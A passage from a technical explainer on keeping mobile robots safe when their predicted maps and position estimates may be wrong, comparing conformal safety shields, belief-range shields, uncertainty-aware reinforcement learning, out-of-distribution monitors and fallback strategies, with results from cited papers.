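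| **Drift correction** | Obstacles displaced by position error | Bounded movement error; every visible obstacle detected; still obstacles | In one office, claimed free volume fell from 34.8 to 5.7 m³ |

Statistical limits don't depend on the cause of an error. If the calibration rooms contain glass doors and someone has marked them correctly, the missed doors count like any other error. But the method can only adjust a margin or a threshold, and neither helps much with a door that the network never detects. If such doors are in 20% of the rooms and the limit allows failure in 15%, the margin around the other boxes has to grow until it covers undetected doors too, and a margin that large may block the whole room. If they are in 5% of the rooms, the method can leave those rooms uncovered. The limit then holds on average, but a robot that works in an office full of glass doors could fail in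 every room.

Drift correction needs no labelled rooms, and it applies to each run separately rather than to an average over places. It protects against position errors just as well in an office full of glass doors, but it doesn't stop the predicted map from missing the doors.

The methods cover different errors, so an engineer can combine them, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. If the whole-room margin fails in up to 15% of rooms and the drift bound in up to 1% of runs, the total is at most 16%. Combining the methods also removes more free space. With a 73 cm margin around the obstacles and free space that shrinks by 3 cm a second, a passage two metres wide would close within ten seconds after the robot last observed it, unless other views had already reduced the boxes.

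## Blocking actions when the map may be wrong

Even when a map is cautious enough, a policy can drive out of the space marked free. A shield is a safety filter that prevents this by blocking every action it cannot show to be safe.

### A shield that trusts one estimate

If a shield uses the same predicted map and position estimate as the policy, it repeats their errors.

For example, suppose that a robot moves on a grid with known craters. It may be in cell A or in cell B, which is directly to the right of A:

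| Move | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | Crater | Free |
| **Left** | Crater | Free |
| **Right** | Free | Crater |
| **Down** | Free | Free |

The robot is in A, but its software reports B. A shield that uses only the reported cell allows up, left and down, but moving up or left would take the robot into a crater. A shield that allows a move only if it is safe from both cells allows only down. If there were also a crater below A, this second shield would block every move.

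### Checking every possible state

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* applies this idea to taxiing aircraft. The shield works as follows:

1. Before the run, software calculates the risk of each action in each state. This is the probability of a failure within five steps if the aircraft acts as safely as possible afterwards and always knows its state. The shield accepts an action if this risk is at most $\lambda$.
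2. The researchers calibrate the perception network with conformal prediction, so that it returns a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%.
3. For each new image, the shield allows only the actions that it accepts in every state in the set.
4. If no action is left, the aircraft is stuck.

The case study used a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft. The robot had to follow the centre line of a taxiway for up to 30 steps. The network sorted each camera image into one of 15 states, one for each combination of five sideways positions and three headings. The robot failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far.

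The researchers compared this shield with one that uses only the network's single best estimate, which never gets stuck because it allows at least one action in every state. The conformal shield generally made failures less likely. With 95% sets, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the single estimate. With 99% or 99.5% sets, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

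An engineer could apply the same rule to predicted maps by allowing a move only if the robot's body touches no hazard on any plausible map. This is equivalent to using one map that marks a cell as hazardous if any plausible map does. Dixit and colleagues' enlarged boxes have a similar effect because they cover the places where the chairs might be.

### From one step to a whole run

A small risk at each step can add up to a large one over a run. The same paper proves that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

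$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n,$$

provided that the robot always knows its true state, starts safely and never gets stuck. This gives the following limits:

| Risk allowed per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| **1%** | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| **0.1%** | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

The strictest shield in the case study allowed a risk of 10% per step, so over 30 steps it would guarantee only that the total risk is at most 96%. The real risk is usually much lower, because few steps are as dangerous as the shield allows. But a robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 6,000 in ten minutes. To guarantee a total risk below 1% over that time, the shield could allow a risk of only about 1 in 600,000 per decision.

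Some earlier shields compare each action with the safest one available in the same state. They always leave the robot at least one action, but they can't guarantee a safe run, because even the safest action may be dangerous.

The proof does not cover perception errors. For a robot that makes such errors, the researchers aim for a weaker guarantee that, after each allowed action, the robot has a high probability of still having a safe way to continue, assuming it perceives its state correctly from then on. They have not proved this either, because the proof would require calibration images from the same mix of situations that the shielded robot meets. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running and recalibrating repeatedly, but leave this to future work.

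### Keeping a range of beliefs

The conformal shield uses only the latest image, although earlier images and actions can rule out many states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a shield that uses this history.

The method first estimates how often the network gives each answer in each true state. If the network reports state B for 5 of 100 images taken in state A, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 11.3%. The shield uses this whole interval rather than the 5% estimate.

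As the robot moves, the shield updates its belief, which is the probability of being in each state. Because the error rates are intervals, the result is a range of beliefs. In an example with numbers from Scarbro and Mangal, the probability that the robot is in B starts between 40% and 60%. The robot stays where it is, and the network reports B. The probability of this report is 70–90% if the robot is in B and 20–40% if it is in A. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of being in B is at least

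$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 54\%$$

and at most 87%. On the grid above, moving up is safe only from B. A shield that requires a 60% probability of safety therefore blocks the move. A shield that used the middle of each interval would calculate 73% and allow it.

The error rates for a given state don't depend on how often the robot visits it, so they remain valid when the policy changes. They can still change with conditions such as lighting, and the intervals account only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of images.

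Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields with policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the obstacle task, a robot moved on a 7-by-7 grid for up to 25 steps and received only three different observations, so many cells looked the same. If the shield blocked the policy's choice, the robot took a random allowed action instead. These are the results with ordinary perception errors, from 200 runs per setting:

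| Shield | Required probability of safety | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief range** | 95% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| **Single belief** | 95% | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| **Latest observation only** | 95% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| **Belief range** | 80% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 31% |
| **Single belief** | 90% | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| **Latest observation only** | 90% | 12.5% | 78% | 9.5% |

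The first three rows show the setting with the fewest failures for each shield, and the others show the setting with the most safe finishes.

With a 95% requirement, the belief-range shield failed about a third as often as the single-belief shield, mostly because more of its runs got stuck. Among runs that did not get stuck, 28% failed with the belief range and 34% with the single belief, a difference that could be due to chance. With an 80% requirement, the belief-range shield did no better than the single-belief shield at 95%. Scarbro and Mangal didn't test requirements above 95%, so a stricter single-belief shield might have matched the belief-range shield's 5.5% failure rate. The results show that the belief-range shield is more cautious, but they are weak evidence that it prevents more failures at the same level of caution.

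The formal guarantee is also loose. A 95% guarantee per step ensures only a 27.7% probability ($0.95^{25}$) that the robot will avoid failure for 25 steps, whereas 94.5% of the test runs avoided failure. Guaranteeing 95% for the whole run would require about 99.8% per step.

They also compared their shields with the conformal shield on the simulated taxiing task. With 99.5% sets, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished safely in 2%. With 95% sets, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The single-belief shield finished safely in 38% of runs, more than any other shield, but failed in 47%.

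Computing time is another obstacle. On a taxiing task with 16 states, the belief-range shield took 83 milliseconds per decision, and it was impractical on tasks with 82 and 344 states. The layout was also known in these tasks. If the layout is uncertain, the state must also include which map is correct, and 20 uncertain cells allow more than a million possible maps.

### What the sensor never supplied

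No shield can recover information that the sensor didn't record. In a belief update, each observation multiplies the odds between two states by the ratio of its probabilities in those states. If the observation is equally likely in both, the ratio is 1, and repeating the observation doesn't change the odds.

Suppose that 2% of the doorways that look open contain a closed glass door, which the camera never detects. A shield that requires a 95% probability of safety lets the robot drive into all of these doors, while one that requires 99% blocks every doorway, including the 98% that are open. The robot needs another source of information, such as an ultrasonic sensor or a building plan that marks the glass doors, to tell the open doorways from the closed ones.

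This limit may also partly explain why even the safest setting of the belief-range shield failed in 25.5% of runs on the taxiing task with real perception errors. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that a single noisy image often fits several positions that require different steering.

### Training a policy to respect its own uncertainty

A policy can also learn to avoid situations in which its information is unreliable. In *EIRM-RL*, Zhang, Wang and Wen trained a wheeled robot to do this using camera images and the direction and distance to a goal, without a predicted map. They borrowed the idea from satellite navigation, where a receiver calculates a limit that its position error is very unlikely to exceed and gives an alert if this limit is too large.

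Their system uses several networks to predict the robot's next state and the risk of a collision. It calculates an error limit from the known range of sensor bias, the predicted noise and the disagreement between the networks. During training, it combines this limit with the predicted collision risk in one score and increases a penalty whenever the average score is too high. In the published formula, more uncertainty lowers the score, which is presumably a sign error. The constraint limits the average risk but, unlike a shield, doesn't block individual actions.

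The table shows collision rates from 100 simulated test runs per setting. SAC is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and SMBPO is a constrained method that uses only the predicted collision risk and the disagreement between networks.

| Method | Office, mild noise | Office, severe noise | Canteen, mild noise | Canteen, severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAC** | 27% | 33% | 27% | 33% |
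| **SMBPO** | 5% | 14% | 12% | 35% |
| **EIRM-RL** | 0% | 2% | 9% | 34% |

EIRM-RL greatly reduced collisions in the office, where obstacles were static. In the canteen, which had moving pedestrians, it did not reduce collisions under severe noise. The paper's text reports a 48% reduction relative to SAC in that setting, but its results show collision rates of 34% for EIRM-RL and 33% for SAC. EIRM-RL did reach the goal more often, in 66% of runs compared with 57% for SAC.

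The severe noise was at the edge of the range used in training, so the test is only weak evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar errors. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that real sensor errors may not follow the normal distribution they assumed. Removing the disagreement between networks from the error limit lowered the average reward by only 3.35%, while removing the whole risk score lowered it by more than 30%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the other parts of the score.

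### Warnings about unfamiliar scenes

Another kind of monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, compares each new input with the training data and warns if the two differ too much. This can be useful, for example, when a robot trained in offices enters a greenhouse. But according to *Monitizer* (2024), a monitor that detects one kind of unfamiliar input well may do badly on another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends monitoring the sensor data, the models and the whole system, and looking for gradual changes as well as single odd inputs.

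A predicted map can be wrong in a familiar scene and right in an unfamiliar one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that networks often misclassify some of their own training examples. Suppose that 1% of camera frames are unfamiliar, and that the map misses a hazard in 20% of those and 0.5% of the rest. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would then give a warning for only 29% of the missed hazards, because familiar frames are so much more common.

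Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects wrong predictions. Their experiments showed that excellent scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. For a predicted map, an engineer can use held-out places to measure what share of missed hazards triggered a warning and what share of correctly mapped frames triggered a false one.

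Like disagreement between networks, warnings about unfamiliar scenes miss confident errors in ordinary surroundings, such as a glass door in a normal office.

### When the robot has no allowed action

A robot with no allowed action needs a fallback, such as looking again, slowing down, stopping or calling an operator. The tests of the conformal and belief-range shields included no fallback and ended the run when the robot got stuck.

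To get new information when it looks again, the robot should turn or move its camera within space it has already observed, because more pictures from the same place would probably repeat the error. Slowing down helps only with obstacles that the sensor can detect.

Stopping is usually safe for a small wheeled robot on a level floor. But a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than if it had kept moving. An underwater robot can drift with the current after its motors stop. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and then needs a safe place to land.

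An operator may be able to resolve a situation that the software can't, but needs time to understand it. If this takes ten seconds, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 150 metres before the operator responds. The car therefore needs an automatic fallback during that time.

The robot also has to be able to reach its fallback. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a drone that lands when a monitor flags its perception as unreliable. Its planner changes the normal route as little as possible while keeping a safe recovery area within reach. According to the paper, earlier work often assumes that a safe fallback is always available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield with a similar rule, which allows an action only if a backup policy is very likely to be able to return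 the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps.

The right fallback can depend on what is nearby. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a legged robot that should avoid a person on a ladder even if something else triggered the alarm. If the alarm came from an unreliable map, the robot should choose a stopping or landing place that it observed before the problem began.

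### Testing the policy and shield together

Engineers should report failures, standstills and safe completions together, because each figure alone can be misleading. In the obstacle task, the observation-only shield had the fewest failures, but at that setting it never finished a run. The single-belief shield at 90% had the most safe completions, but it also failed in 30% of runs.

The test should also continue after the robot gets stuck. If the fallback led to an accident in 10% of the stuck runs, the belief-range shield's failure rate at 95% would rise from 5.5% to nearly 14%.

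An engineer who adds a shield to a policy trained without one needs to test the two together. Blocking actions can take the robot to places the policy seldom visited in training, where its sensors may also produce different map errors. The policy may keep proposing the same blocked action and leave the robot stuck. Scarbro and Mangal trained their policies without a shield, which may have added to the number of stuck runs.

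Training with the shield can reduce these problems. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), doing so improved final performance and reduced rapid switching between commands. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) stresses using the same shield during training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained this way can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints.

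A policy trained with a safety filter may come to depend on it. In *FAITH* (2026), the reward contains no safety term, so training does little to discourage dangerous actions that the filter would correct. The filter is also a learned approximation, and *FAITH* states that the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to the system in use.

High reward alone doesn't justify removing the shield either. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained without a shield in a grid world with lava. The agent earned a reasonable reward but kept entering the lava throughout training. An engineer can run the policy from the same starts with and without the shield, using the predicted map both times, and count the shield's interventions as well as the three outcomes. If the shield intervenes often, the policy probably needs more training with it.
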